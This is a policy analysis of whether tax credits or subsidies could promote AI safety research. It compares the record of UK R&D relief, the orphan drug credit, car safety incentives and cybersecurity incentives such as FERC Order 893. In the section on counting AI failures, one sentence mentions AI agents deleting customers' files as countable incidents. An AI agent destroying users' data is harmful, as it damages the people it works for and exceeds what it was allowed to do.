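Most of the bad claims were simple. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) gives an illustrative example in which a tax agent persuades a small restaurant that developing recipes counts as research. The restaurant receives £4,000, of which the agent keeps £1,600. A year later the restaurant has to repay the full £4,000 with interest. The audits of 2021–22 claims suggest that this example is broadly realistic. Inspectors rejected 30% of claims outright because the company had done no qualifying research, and another 21% because it had claimed too much. In hotels and catering, 91% of the money claimed was improper. The share was 64% among first-time claimants, compared with 21% among the rest.

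Inspectors saw signs of fraud in fewer than one claim in ten. The other improper claims came from mistakes, carelessness and optimistic readings of the rules. Specialist agents encouraged some improper claims, but not all of them. Improper claims made up 28% of the value of claims prepared with such an agent and 21% of the value of the others.

Britain responded with many measures at once:

- It raised the number of staff checking research claims from about 100 to more than 500. In 2023–24 they checked 17% of claims, up from 10% a year earlier.
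- From August 2023 it required every claimant to describe its projects on a form, and to name a responsible company officer and any agent involved. About half of claimants had previously sent no supporting information.
- It required most first-time claimants to give notice that they intended to claim.
- It largely stopped paying refunds into agents' bank accounts, which more than 90% of the claims with signs of fraud had used.
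- It cut the rate of the small-company relief, whose generosity had attracted abuse.

Nobody can say how much each of these contributed. HMRC told the auditor that the form had helped. The number of claims from small and medium-sized companies fell by 23% in a year, with some of the steepest falls in hospitality and the arts, where real research is rare. Companies also needed time to learn the new procedure. CIOT's *R&D compliance activity and new compliance measures* (2023), an update from a professional body for tax advisers, reports that the failure rate on the form fell from 45% at first to around 15%.

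HMRC's checks also burdened honest companies. The average check in 2023–24 took 246 days, and almost a quarter ended with no change to the claim. Complaints doubled, and HMRC upheld 207 of the 475 it decided that year. One remedy is to settle doubtful points before a company claims. ACCA's *Research and Development tax relief update* describes a free, voluntary pilot, launched in May 2026, that gives smaller companies early guidance on complex or risky parts of a claim. An AI safety credit would need similar guidance from the start, because so many claims would involve doubtful points.

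### The orphan drug credit

The US tax credit for "orphan" drugs, Arbel's preferred model for a safety credit, has a better reputation than any of these schemes. Introduced in 1983, it covered half the cost of clinical trials of drugs for rare diseases, generally those with fewer than 200,000 American patients. Hundreds of these drugs have since won approval, and Arbel says the law created a category of treatments that drug companies had effectively abandoned.

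Market exclusivity also contributed to this result. The same law gave an approved orphan drug seven years during which regulators would not normally approve a rival's version of the same drug for the same disease. For a drug that sells at a high price, exclusivity can be worth far more than a discount on the trials. A safety credit would not come with exclusivity, and the 25% proposal would do nearly the opposite by making companies publish their findings.

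Companies also favored the most profitable of the rare diseases. *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Yin, 2008) tracked new clinical trials for a large set of these diseases. Trials rose significantly and stayed higher for the more common ones, but the effect on the rarest didn't last. The credit cut the cost of a trial by the same proportion for every disease, so companies still preferred those with more paying patients. AI developers would probably behave similarly, spending a safety credit first on work that customers also want, such as privacy and reliability.

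Drug companies soon learned to qualify for the credit by defining common diseases narrowly. The maker of a cancer drug could define its market as patients with one mutation, a practice critics call salami slicing. Yin's *R&D Policy, Agency Costs and Innovation in Personalized Medicine* (2009) found that the law had increased trials for rare subdivisions of common diseases. Some of these subdivisions made medical sense, since two tumors in the same organ may need different drugs. Others mostly helped companies qualify for the credit. A company could seek orphan status for a drug against a common adult disease by testing it in the few children who had the disease, until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided in 2018 to stop granting most such requests.

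The FDA generally requires a company to give a medical reason why the drug would not suit the other patients. The FDA must also recognize the disease as rare before the company can claim the credit for its trials, and must approve the drug before the company can sell it. The tax authority therefore never has to judge the science. An AI safety credit would start without an agency in this role, and Narotzki notes that tax officials might need extensive retraining or outside experts to compensate.

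Congress halved the orphan drug credit to 25% in its 2017 tax law, after the House had voted to abolish it. One advantage of research subsidies, according to Arbel, is that governments can scale them up or down as AI develops. But this flexibility also means that a company deciding whether to start a five-year interpretability program can't be sure the credit will last that long, so it will give the credit less weight in its decision.

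### Whether AI labs would bother to cheat

Arbel accepts that the most serious objection to a research subsidy is the difficulty of separating safety research from ordinary AI development. He and Eyal propose attestation and audits to address this. He also argues that labs would have little reason to cheat. Because labs already have all the incentive they need to make their models more powerful, he considers it "economically irrational" for them to design elaborate schemes to redirect a modest safety subsidy to that work, especially with their reputations at stake.

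Some of the British evidence supports him. Error and fraud account for only about 1.3% of the value of large businesses' claims, far below the rate for small companies. Among smaller businesses' claims for 2021–22, the improper share was 12% for those covering more than £1 million of research and about half for many of the small ones. HMRC assigns a compliance manager to each of roughly 2,000 of the country's largest businesses and reviews all of their research claims. The leading AI labs would be easy to supervise in this way, and none of them would risk a scandal by making an improper claim for £4,000.

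But the record also shows that relabelling can be simple. The Chinese companies moved travel and office costs from one line of their accounts to another. In Chen's model, overstating research slightly costs a company little, but the cost rises steeply as the relabelled share grows. British companies made improper claims for small sums, mostly without any sign of intent to defraud. Arbel's argument applies to a lab that would have to move engineers or chips to cheat, but a lab can relabel spending without moving either.

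Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of what a small change of label would be worth. If safety takes about 6% of its research computing, or roughly $250 million a quarter, each additional percentage point would be about $42 million. At a 25% rate, moving the estimate from 6% to 7% would bring in more than $10 million a quarter. A manager could make that change without lying, by counting a little more product work as alignment research, and a competent tax department would ask whether more of that work could be counted.

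The low British error rate for large companies also offers limited reassurance, because it counts claims that break the rules but not claims for genuine research that a company would have done anyway. Under a list as broad as the one in the US proposal, a lab could honestly claim for ordinary product studies, and none of those claims would count as errors.

Arbel is therefore probably right that the big labs wouldn't commit fraud for a modest credit, but his argument doesn't show that the credit would lead them to do much more safety work.

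### Telling safety research from capability research

Tax authorities have struggled to separate research from overhead, even though the two are quite different. A British company claiming the credit has to explain how its project sought an advance in science or technology and tried to overcome an uncertainty that a professional in the field could not easily have resolved. A restaurant with a new sauce fails this test, and an inspector can see that without advanced scientific training.

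Capability research, which makes models more powerful, passes the test as easily as safety research does. Both try to resolve real technical uncertainties, often with the same people and chips. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to judge the work's purpose or its effect, and in AI the two often differ. Researchers concerned with safety did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. The technique then helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. Inspectors could reasonably have disagreed about whether to allow a claim for that work as safety research, depending on whether they judged its purpose or its effect.

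The method that exposed relabelling in China would also be hard to repeat with AI labs. It worked because companies reported research and other administrative costs separately, so relabelling showed up as a rise in research costs and a matching fall in administrative costs. When a lab reclassifies capability research as safety research, its total research spending stays the same. The change would be visible only if the lab had reported the two kinds separately, under fixed definitions, before the credit gave it a reason to relabel. Anthropic treats its computing as a single pool and keeps no such accounts.

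Random audits would face a similar difficulty. Britain could calculate an error rate because its inspectors had a legal definition of research to apply, and companies accepted the outcome of 89% of the checks settled in 2023–24. If two competent reviewers disagreed about whether an alignment project was safety work, the government could not reliably count the claim as an error. It could therefore report very few errors in the first years of a safety credit mainly because nobody could identify them.

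## Paying for safety equipment: the record of car safety incentives

An inspector can easily see whether a car has a safety device, but finding out whether the device saves lives is much harder. Car safety incentives have sometimes rewarded devices before anyone had enough crash data to tell. Most of these incentives were insurance discounts, which work like a subsidy for the car's owner. If a state requires a discount larger than the savings on claims, other drivers make up the difference through their premiums.

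### Antilock brakes on the track and on the road

Florida, New Jersey and New York require insurers to offer discounts for features such as antilock brakes. In an emergency, most drivers brake too hard and lock the wheels. Drivers can't steer when the front wheels are locked, and the car can spin if the rear wheels lock. An antilock system detects a wheel that is about to lock, then releases and reapplies its brake many times a second.

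Antilock brakes did very well in trials. Between 1988 and 1991 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, tested 14 vehicles with four-wheel antilock brakes at a track in Ohio. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) reports that the vehicles stayed straight in all 494 straight-line stops with the system on. With it off, they did not stay straight in 72 of 88 stops on a slippery wet sealant. The system also shortened stops on ordinary wet pavement by 14%, though it lengthened them on gravel by 28%. In 1991 Congress told NHTSA to consider requiring antilock brakes, and by 1994 more than half of new cars had them.

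The first doubts about antilock brakes came from insurance claims. In January 1994 the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurers' research group, compared 1992 models that had antilock brakes as standard with their 1991 versions, which did not. It found little or no difference in the number or cost of collision damage claims. This was weak evidence about serious crashes, since many of the claims came from low-speed bumps that no braking system would have prevented.

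Deaths gave a clearer and stranger result. Kahane (1994), in *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars*, used federal records of fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993. He compared the last two model years of each car without antilock brakes with the first two that had them. To allow for differences in how many of these cars were on the road, he divided each count by the number of cars in fatal multi-vehicle crashes on dry roads, where the brakes seemed to make little difference:

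| Cars in fatal crashes | Without antilock brakes | With antilock brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Several vehicles, dry road (comparison group) | 1,021 | 858 |
| Car ran off the road | 431 | 463 |
| Ratio to comparison group | 0.422 | 0.540 |
| Several vehicles, wet road | 246 | 158 |
| Ratio to comparison group | 0.241 | 0.184 |

Cars with antilock brakes had 24% fewer fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads and 27% fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, animals and trains, but 28% more fatal run-off-road crashes. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out. In 1996 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found the same 28% increase in later crashes. That July NHTSA indefinitely deferred a possible mandate for antilock brakes.

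### Why the brakes disappointed

Safety experts proposed several explanations. Drivers might lift their foot off the pedal when it began to vibrate, or pump it as they had learned to do with ordinary brakes. They might trust the new brakes too much and drive faster. Or they might panic and jerk the steering wheel. A car with locked wheels slides straight on even if the driver does this, but antilock brakes let the car turn, so it may leave the road.

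NHTSA spent several years testing these ideas with driver interviews, crash reviews and a simulator. It found little evidence for any of them except that drivers were unfamiliar with the brakes. In a study of road speeds, it found no significant difference between drivers with and without antilock brakes. From 1995, regulators, manufacturers and insurers taught the public to "stomp, stay, and steer".

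The researchers Harless and Hoffer found that the extra deaths in cars with antilock brakes from 1993 to 1995 were almost all among drinking drivers, who had 64% more fatal crashes in these cars than expected. Sober drivers had 11% fewer than expected. The excess had disappeared by 1996 to 1998.

With more data, from crashes between 1995 and 2007, Kahane and Dang found that antilock brakes still raised fatal run-off-road crashes by 9% in cars, and by 34% on wet, snowy or icy roads. They had no convincing explanation for the increase. The brakes did reduce crashes of all severities by 6% in cars and 8% in light trucks (a category that includes pickups, SUVs and vans), so a small discount on damage claims is reasonable. But their net effect on deaths was close to zero, so incentives meant to reward saved lives paid for a benefit that did not appear.

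The discounts no longer serve any purpose they had as an incentive. Almost every new American car now has antilock brakes because a later mandate for stability control in effect requires them, so a discount for antilock brakes on a new car rewards buyers for a choice they didn't make. Insurers can also be slow to update their lists of discounted equipment. In 2013 some still gave discounts for motorized seat belts, which were decades old, but seldom for stability control, which was by then compulsory.

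### Stability control

Electronic stability control, the device that brought antilock brakes into every new car, also started as a promising luxury. It compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going and, if the two differ, brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power to correct the car's course. Mercedes-Benz first offered it in 1997, and by 2004 enough equipped cars were on the road for a preliminary analysis, which found large reductions in fatal single-vehicle crashes.

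In a 2007 analysis, NHTSA compared vehicles that had stability control with the same models that had only antilock brakes. Cars with stability control had 36% fewer fatal run-off-road crashes and 14% fewer fatal crashes of all kinds. For light trucks, the reductions were 70% and 28%. In April 2007 the agency issued a rule requiring stability control in all new passenger vehicles by September 2011. Before the rule took effect, manufacturers were already fitting it to 22% of new cars and 53% of new light trucks.

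Part of the difference between the two devices may be how much each depends on the driver. Antilock brakes work only when the driver presses the pedal, and they work best if the driver presses hard and steers gently. The track drivers were experts who knew this. Stability control can act before the driver notices any danger. For AI security, this is a reason to prefer equipment that works whatever the staff do. A hardware limit on how fast data can leave a server holding model weights is a better candidate for a subsidy than a login key that employees can avoid using.

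### The airbag fleet that nobody built

The US government tried to learn about airbags before requiring them, but its plan collapsed within months. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) describes what happened in detail. Albaum was an executive at an insurance company that campaigned for airbags, and he does not claim to be neutral.

By 1976 General Motors had sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags in three years, although it could have made 100,000 a year. The transportation secretary, William Coleman, was convinced airbags worked and expected automatic protection to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. But he feared the public would reject a mandate. Drivers had hated the federally required devices that kept a car from starting until its occupants fastened their seat belts, so Congress had recently banned the requirement.

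In December 1976 Coleman proposed a demonstration in which manufacturers would sell 500,000 cars with automatic protection over two years, charging no more than $100 for airbags across the front seat or $50 for the driver's side alone. He put the total cost at $86 million, of which buyers would pay $36 million and the industry most of the rest. On January 18, 1977, two days before the administration left office, he announced agreements under which Ford would build 140,000 cars with driver's airbags and General Motors would prepare to build 300,000 cars with airbags. Three insurers offered or confirmed 30% discounts on the parts of the premium that cover medical costs.

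The manufacturers had insisted on the right to withdraw from the demonstration if the government proposed a new rule on automatic protection. Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, proposed one that March. In June he ordered manufacturers to put airbags or automatic seat belts in all new cars by September 1983, with large cars starting two years earlier. He asked the companies to continue with the demonstration anyway, but Ford refused. The government never got the demonstration fleet, and the Reagan administration rescinded the rule in October 1981, before it took effect.

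This deprived regulators of a great deal of information. In April 1976 they had records of just 89 crashes in which airbags had inflated, and the head of NHTSA called the lack of field data the "Achilles heel" of the case for airbags. The insurer State Farm later counted 27 inflations per 100 million miles. At that rate, if Ford and General Motors had put all 440,000 cars on the road and owners had driven each one 10,000 miles a year, there would have been roughly 1,200 inflations a year.

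Coleman mainly wanted to persuade the public, but regulators might also have learned from the crashes about the risk to children. One of the four people killed in those first 89 crashes was an unrestrained infant who had been lying on the front seat.

### The government's own airbag cars

Raymond Peck, the NHTSA administrator who rescinded the rule, believed that airbags saved lives and looked for other ways to get them into cars. Ford still had an unused pilot production line, so Peck planned to make the government its customer. The government asked for bids in 1983, and Ford supplied 5,000 of its 1985 Tempo sedans with driver's airbags.

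GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) found that NHTSA had the authority to treat the purchase as research and to encourage other fleet owners to order similar cars. In her speech *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars* (1985), Transportation Secretary Dole said that NHTSA had paid for the airbags. She hoped the cars would protect federal employees, provide crash data and encourage manufacturers to offer airbags to the public. NHTSA also paid to fit airbags to 539 police cars.

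The airbags worked reliably. *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* (Roberts, 1989) reports that the government's fleets had driven about 315 million miles and had 167 crashes in which airbags inflated. In those crashes, fourteen drivers had moderate or serious injuries and none had worse. One driver died when a Tempo hit a heavy truck at a closing speed of about 95 miles an hour, and the impact destroyed the electrical system before the airbag could inflate. Two airbags went off in parked, empty cars, and engineers changed both designs.

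The fleet was too small to show how many lives airbags would save. It also couldn't show how passenger airbags would perform, because the cars had none, and presumably few of the drivers carried children to work. Ford was worried about children sitting close to a passenger airbag. In 1987, at Ford's request, NHTSA agreed to accept cars with only a driver's airbag until September 1993, partly to give manufacturers time to solve the problem.

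Then customers began to demand airbags on both sides, and manufacturers supplied them before they had a solution. Between 1989 and 2003 NHTSA investigated the deaths of 184 children, 93 drivers and 13 adult passengers killed by airbags. Most of the children had been unrestrained or in rear-facing seats. Later designs almost eliminated such deaths. Airbags saved far more people than they killed, though estimates of how much they reduced driver deaths varied. IIHS put the reduction at 19% in 1991, while NHTSA put it at 8% or 12% in 1994, depending on the method.

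The purchase helped keep airbags in production, but it didn't create a market. Ford offered the same airbag to the public for about $815 and by February 1987 had sold it in only 749 cars. A sales drive raised the total to about 1,450 by the start of May, and that month Ford temporarily cut the price to $295. Sales rose sharply only after NHTSA's rule on automatic protection had returned, Chrysler and Ford had made airbags standard on many models, and the news had begun to feature drivers who had walked away from terrible crashes. In the 1990 model year, 2.3 million new cars had driver's airbags. Government purchases could similarly help keep a new AI security product on the market, but officials shouldn't expect other customers to follow automatically.

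### Discounts and tax credits for airbags

Insurers also paid for airbags before they had much claims data. Allstate announced a discount for airbags in 1973, when almost no cars had them. State Farm long refused to follow because it couldn't predict how much its losses would fall, even though it went to court to save the airbag rule.

By late 1987 most car insurers gave discounts for automatic protection, often at the same rate for airbags and automatic seat belts. They did not distinguish between belts that drivers could unhook and belts they couldn't, although the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had strong evidence that people were much less likely to use the kind they could unhook. In a federal survey that year, 99% of drivers whose cars had motorized belts that could not be disconnected were wearing them, compared with 77% for one common type without a motor. Insurers could easily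 have avoided this mistake by using a car's model name to identify its belt type.

The insurer USAA designed a better incentive in 1988. It gave customers $300 if they bought airbags as optional equipment, in addition to a 60% discount on the part of the premium that covers injuries to a car's occupants. Some of these customers would have bought airbags anyway, but USAA at least avoided paying the $300 for cars that came with them. A subsidy for AI security equipment could do the same by excluding whatever a supplier already includes as standard.

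Insurers later became more careful with new devices. The Associated Press's *Few insurers cut rates for new electronic safety devices* (2016) reported that Hartford's discount was only about $30 a year on a typical $1,000 premium. The discount might grow if claims showed that automatic braking reduced crashes. Keeping it small until then protects the insurer if the device doesn't work, but $30 a year will hardly persuade anyone to buy a different car.

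The US came closest to a direct tax incentive soon after Peck rescinded the airbag rule. Albaum recounts that Senator John Danforth proposed a credit that would cut a manufacturer's taxes by $300 for every airbag-equipped car it built from the 1984 model year on, along with a tax on cars without airbags. He wanted society as a whole to bear the cost. The Treasury and Peck opposed the bill, and it failed. Such a credit would have encouraged manufacturers to install airbags quickly, with no extra reward for making them safe for children.

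Denmark has reduced its registration tax for cars with certain safety equipment, and Japan has helped older drivers pay for cars with automatic braking. Rising sales of equipped cars would not alone show that these incentives worked, since antilock brakes and stability control both spread quickly in the US without a federal tax incentive.

### Crash-test ratings and the untested side

Crash-test ratings reward a car's performance in a crash test rather than the safety equipment installed in it. The US government awards new cars up to five stars, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. A good rating brings better publicity, which can be worth more to a manufacturer than a modest subsidy.

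By 2012 almost every car had a good rating in IIHS's older frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. IIHS then introduced the harder small overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. The test imitates clipping a tree or another car's corner, and the impact misses most of the structure that normally absorbs a frontal crash. Most models did badly at first. Within about four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three quarters of these earned a good rating.

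IIHS then ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all rated good on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side, with three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. The worst was the Toyota RAV4, in which the barrier pushed 13 inches farther into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's, and the door opened. With the bumper covers off, engineers could see differences between the two sides of the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue. But two of the five models that looked symmetrical also did substantially worse on the passenger's side, so an inspector could not have relied on a visual check.

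Manufacturers were not exactly cheating, because IIHS had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that meant improving more models quickly, and every car has a driver but not always a passenger. Still, they often improved only what IIHS measured. IIHS found no such gap in the older test for the two SUVs it checked. Its engineers suggested that this was because many models also undergo that test in countries where the driver sits on the right. A company that expects different assessors to test different parts of its system has less reason to strengthen only one part.

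Mays, a car journalist, reported that IIHS considered choosing at random which side of the car to test, as it already did when testing roofs. A manufacturer that reinforced only one side would then have an even chance of being caught, and IIHS would need only one crash. Instead, IIHS added a separate passenger-side test and required an acceptable or good result to earn its highest award for 2018.

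IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) gives the first results from the new test. None of the 13 cars had a marginal or poor structure, though two were rated marginal overall because the dummy's head slid off the airbag and hit the dashboard. These were different models from the SUVs, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new test. IIHS couldn't crash every model itself, so it also let manufacturers submit video and data from their own tests, which it occasionally audited.

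The original test seems to have measured real differences in safety. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, compared the ratings with actual deaths. According to IIHS's summary of the study, *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. A test can therefore save lives and still leave dangers just outside what it measures.

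### Counting crashes and counting AI failures

Because Americans crash often and the government keeps records, regulators were able to discover that antilock brakes were disappointing. A federal database has covered every fatal crash since 1975. It is the basis for studies such as *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies* (Kahane, 2015), which estimates that safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012.

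AI has no such record for the harms that worry people most. If Kahane had found only a tenth as many crashes in 1994, the same 28% increase could easily have been due to chance. There haven't been enough AI-assisted biological attacks to make a comparison like his. Officials could count more common failures, such as AI agents deleting customers' files, and the incident reports that some states now require would help. But the number of small accidents may not reveal much about the risk of large ones. Antilock brakes, for example, reduced crashes overall but had almost no effect on deaths.

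Analysts would also need a comparison group. Kahane could compare a car with nearly the same car from a year or two earlier, and use crashes that antilock brakes hardly affected to account for how much people drove. Even then, many models got airbags at about the same time as antilock brakes, and early studies that ignored this credited the brakes with lives the airbags had saved. An AI developer changes its training data, safeguards and capabilities at once between models, and outsiders rarely know how much customers use each model.

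Safety equipment is harder to judge by its record when products change quickly. Modern four-wheel antilock brakes became standard on a few cars in 1985, and NHTSA published its first analysis of their effect on deaths nine years later. Most pickups of that period had a simpler, rear-wheel system, which manufacturers were replacing so quickly by 1995 that its effectiveness hardly mattered. AI developers replace their models within months, so officials who waited for failures to accumulate would usually be judging safeguards for a model no longer in use.

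Antilock brakes are a better guide than Volvo's seat belt to what may happen when AI safety practices are rewarded before their benefits are known. The brakes passed careful tests, customers liked them, and some states told insurers to reward their use, but they also made one kind of fatal crash more common. Arbel, who uses the seat belt as his model, argues that rewards for AI safety have little downside, but a similar good-faith mistake with AI could go unnoticed for much longer.

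## Paying for security practices: the record of cybersecurity incentives

Cybersecurity resembles AI safety more closely than car safety does, because nobody can count the attacks that a good defense prevents. American officials have discussed paying companies for better security since at least 2009. One resulting scheme, a federal rule for electric utilities, attracted no applications in its first 14 months. Under another, Maryland pays half the price of some security products without checking whether the buyer ends up any safer.

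### Incentives for an unwritten framework

In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to write a voluntary cybersecurity framework for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. The same order gave three departments 120 days to recommend incentives for adopting it. NIST had 240 days to produce a preliminary version, so the departments had to recommend incentives before the framework's contents were settled.

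The Department of Homeland Security's (DHS's) *Executive Order 13636* (2013) explains that the department could not estimate the cost of adoption because it didn't know what companies would have to do. The benefits were even harder to estimate, and the longer, analytic version of DHS's *Executive Order 13636* (2013) states that many of them were unknown and, to some extent, unknowable.

Without numbers, DHS fell back on comparisons. It reviewed 144 works on incentives, many of them from other fields such as research tax credits and the regulation of utility prices, and held a workshop for about 80 people from government and industry. It then sorted ten kinds of incentive into a top tier, a second tier and a group with too little evidence to rank:

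| Incentive | Likely effectiveness | Cost to taxpayers | Kept for further study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Top tier | High | Yes |
| Rate recovery (letting regulated companies charge customers for security) | Top tier | Low | Yes |
| Insurance combined with legal protection | Second tier | Medium | Yes |
| Preference in government purchasing | Second tier | Low | Yes |
| Tax incentives | Second tier | High | No |
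| Subsidies for reported expenses or loans | Second tier | High | No |
| Technical help; simpler regulation | Too little evidence | Low | Yes |
| Public recognition; disclosure of breaches | Too little evidence | Medium | No |

DHS preferred grants and rate recovery to tax incentives, partly because a grant can arrive before a company has to pay for the work. A tax credit arrives afterward, which doesn't help a company that is short of cash.

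The other reason was cost control. DHS had in mind a fixed grant for meeting the framework, whereas a tax credit covers a share of whatever a company spends. Suppose a company can meet the framework for $1 million, or for $600,000 if it finds a cheaper method. Under a 50% credit, the cheaper method saves the company only $200,000. Under a fixed grant, it saves the company the full $400,000, which doubles the financial incentive to find it.

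DHS's literature review also describes a weakness of fixed grants. Companies start from very different levels of security, and a grant large enough to persuade the worst-protected company to participate will overpay one that already meets most of the standard. The government also needs to know when a company has met the standard.

Public cost seems to have heavily influenced DHS's final choice. DHS dropped tax incentives but kept technical help and simpler regulation, even though it had too little evidence that those two were effective and more evidence for tax incentives. Its final comparison also counted only the cost to taxpayers, which made rate recovery look cheap even though electricity customers would pay for it through their bills.

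The Department of Commerce's *Recommendations to the President on Incentives for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators* advises against further study of tax incentives. The companies and trade groups that Commerce consulted disagreed about which tax incentives, if any, would work. Commerce also thought it would be difficult to make one large enough to persuade companies to take part without costing the government too much. The proposed AI safety credit has the same problem, since even a generous rate would return only about 1% of a large developer's computing bill.

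Commerce was more interested in insurers. It wanted NIST to involve them in writing the framework because they knew a lot about which practices worked and could later charge lower premiums to companies that adopted those practices.

The Treasury wrote the third report, and its tax policy office had helped DHS review the research. When the White House summarized all three reports that August, it listed eight areas to pursue, which included insurance, grants and rate recovery but not tax incentives.

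### After the framework appeared

NIST published the framework in February 2014. It groups security work under five headings (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and lets each company choose targets that suit its own risks, with no pass mark. That flexibility made the framework easy to adopt but a poor basis for payments, because two companies could both truthfully claim to use it even if one had far better defenses. The fixed grant that DHS favored would have needed a much stricter definition of what counted as using it.

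The government mostly offered help instead of money. DHS started a voluntary program with free assessments and advice, and in 2015 Congress gave companies some legal protection for sharing information about threats. Congress did not follow this with a general tax credit for adopting the framework. In 2020 GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that most of the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure still had no method for determining how widely companies had adopted the framework.

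The cybersecurity framework arrived within a year, but officials couldn't use it to measure how much safer a company had become, so it hardly helped them pay for results. This weakens the case for postponing AI safety subsidies until a standard exists.

In March 2024 NSTAC, a presidential advisory committee of executives mostly from telecommunications and technology companies, revived the idea of tax incentives. Its report, *Measuring and Incentivizing the Adoption of Cybersecurity Best Practices* (2024), recommends that the White House's cyber office develop a strategy for financial incentives such as tax deductions or grants. The report argues that companies leave the benefit to national security out of their decisions, much like the case for AI safety subsidies.

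NSTAC also asked for a Cybersecurity Measurement Center of Excellence in the Commerce Department to combine data that agencies hold separately. It wanted the government to treat cyber statistics like economic statistics. The committee was therefore asking for the payments and for a way to judge them at the same time, 11 years after DHS had called for research on better measures. Some of its members' companies might have claimed the incentives or sold the products that others bought with them, so its support for tax breaks is less credible than its support for measurement.

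### The rule for electric utilities

Congress had already ordered one financial incentive. The infrastructure law of November 2021 told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity, to reward utilities for investing in advanced cybersecurity and for sharing information about threats. The result was Order 893, which FERC issued in April 2023 and published as FERC's *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (2023). Electricity customers fund the reward through their bills. A utility claims it as follows:

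1. It can choose from a prequalified list of two items. One is taking part in the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), through which utilities and the government exchange information about threats. The other is monitoring traffic inside the utility's own network, to catch intruders who have got past its outer defenses. FERC presumes that both improve security materially, but objectors can argue that an item wouldn't do so at a particular utility.
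2. For anything else, the utility has to make its own case. FERC looks for a specific recommendation in a federal agency's alert or advisory that also corresponds to NIST's framework and its catalogue of controls. Its example is a procedure for backing up data.
3. A senior person at the utility attests that no law, reliability standard or legal settlement requires the investment. If one system both meets a requirement and goes beyond it, only the extra part qualifies.
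4. The utility also attests that the spending is new, meaning that it had not been paying for materially the same thing for more than three months. Information sharing is exempt from this condition.
5. After a comment period, normally 21 days, FERC decides whether the investment qualifies and whether the resulting rates are reasonable.
6. The utility recovers each year's cost from customers over up to five years, earning a return on the part they haven't yet paid. It can do this with the spending of up to five years, or indefinitely for information sharing.
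7. It reports every June on what it spent. If the practice becomes mandatory, the incentive ends immediately.

The last condition is sensible because it stops customers from paying a bonus for work a utility has to do anyway. An AI safety subsidy could include the same condition.

The prequalified list is short because FERC wanted a high degree of confidence that each item would improve security at every utility. Companies and trade groups had suggested many others, including multifactor authentication, tools for checking suppliers' software and tests that try to break into a utility's own systems. FERC found that the suggestions lacked evidence or were too vague. James Danly, the only commissioner to dissent, objected to a standard that depended on an agency's confidence.

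Danly had a point, but FERC had some reason to be strict about what it listed. A listed practice would have the presumption in its favor both at a large utility with a sophisticated security team and at a rural cooperative with hardly any security staff. The alternative route at least let a utility argue that a practice suited its own circumstances.

The list's bigger weakness was that neither item seemed likely to get utilities to do much more than they already did. Many already belonged to CRISP, and a group representing publicly owned utilities said members were highly satisfied with it. FERC let existing members claim the incentive anyway because Congress had told it to encourage participation.

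FERC ordered a mandatory network monitoring standard for the more important systems in January 2023, three months before it issued the incentive. It approved that standard in June 2025, with the first compliance deadlines in 2028. Until a deadline arrives, a utility can claim the incentive for complying early. State regulators from Maryland and Pennsylvania had warned that this would reward delay, because people drafting a new standard could lengthen the period in which utilities earned the incentive for following it. FERC acknowledged the risk but said it would still review whether each proposed timetable was reasonable.

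### Paying without a measure of security

FERC does not ask a utility to show that the benefits of an investment exceed its cost. It considered such a test but decided it would be impractical, because the benefits of cybersecurity are even harder to quantify than those of a new transmission line. It also declined to check afterward whether the investment had improved security, partly because a strong defense may deter attackers from trying.

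Congress had specifically mentioned performance-based rewards. FERC asked commenters to suggest suitable measures, but none of them supported the idea, and FERC concluded that such rewards would be premature. Danly thought this was too timid and proposed letting utilities apply for rewards tied to the number and severity of their cybersecurity incidents.

Paying utilities for having fewer incidents could easily reward the wrong ones. If one utility installs network monitoring and discovers four intrusions, while its neighbor has no monitoring and discovers none, the neighbor gets the reward under a simple count of incidents. A utility that expects to lose money for each incident also has a reason to classify a doubtful one as a technical fault. Counting only severe incidents would make concealment harder, but most utilities would have none in a typical year whether or not their defenses were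 any good.

NSTAC describes other obstacles to measurement:

- A defense that stops a criminal may be useless against a foreign intelligence service, so a score means little unless it names the attacker. (RAND's levels for protecting AI model weights do this.)
- Companies often buy a new product for each new threat, which leaves little time to collect evidence on what works over the long run.
- Many assessments are subjective, and companies then combine them with what NSTAC calls "bad math".
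- Insurers may have useful data on which practices their customers follow, but nobody had established how much it could tell the government.

Companies have much the same trouble judging their own defenses, which helps explain why they may spend too little on them.

### Why no utility applied

FERC counted about 1,669 utilities that could apply and expected 50 applications a year. It had received none by September 2024, when that rate would have produced nearly 60.

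The most likely explanation is that the reward was too small. Utilities can normally recover reasonable security costs from customers anyway, so the incentive doesn't make security cheaper for them. It only lets them treat an expense they would usually recover at once as an investment that earns a return.

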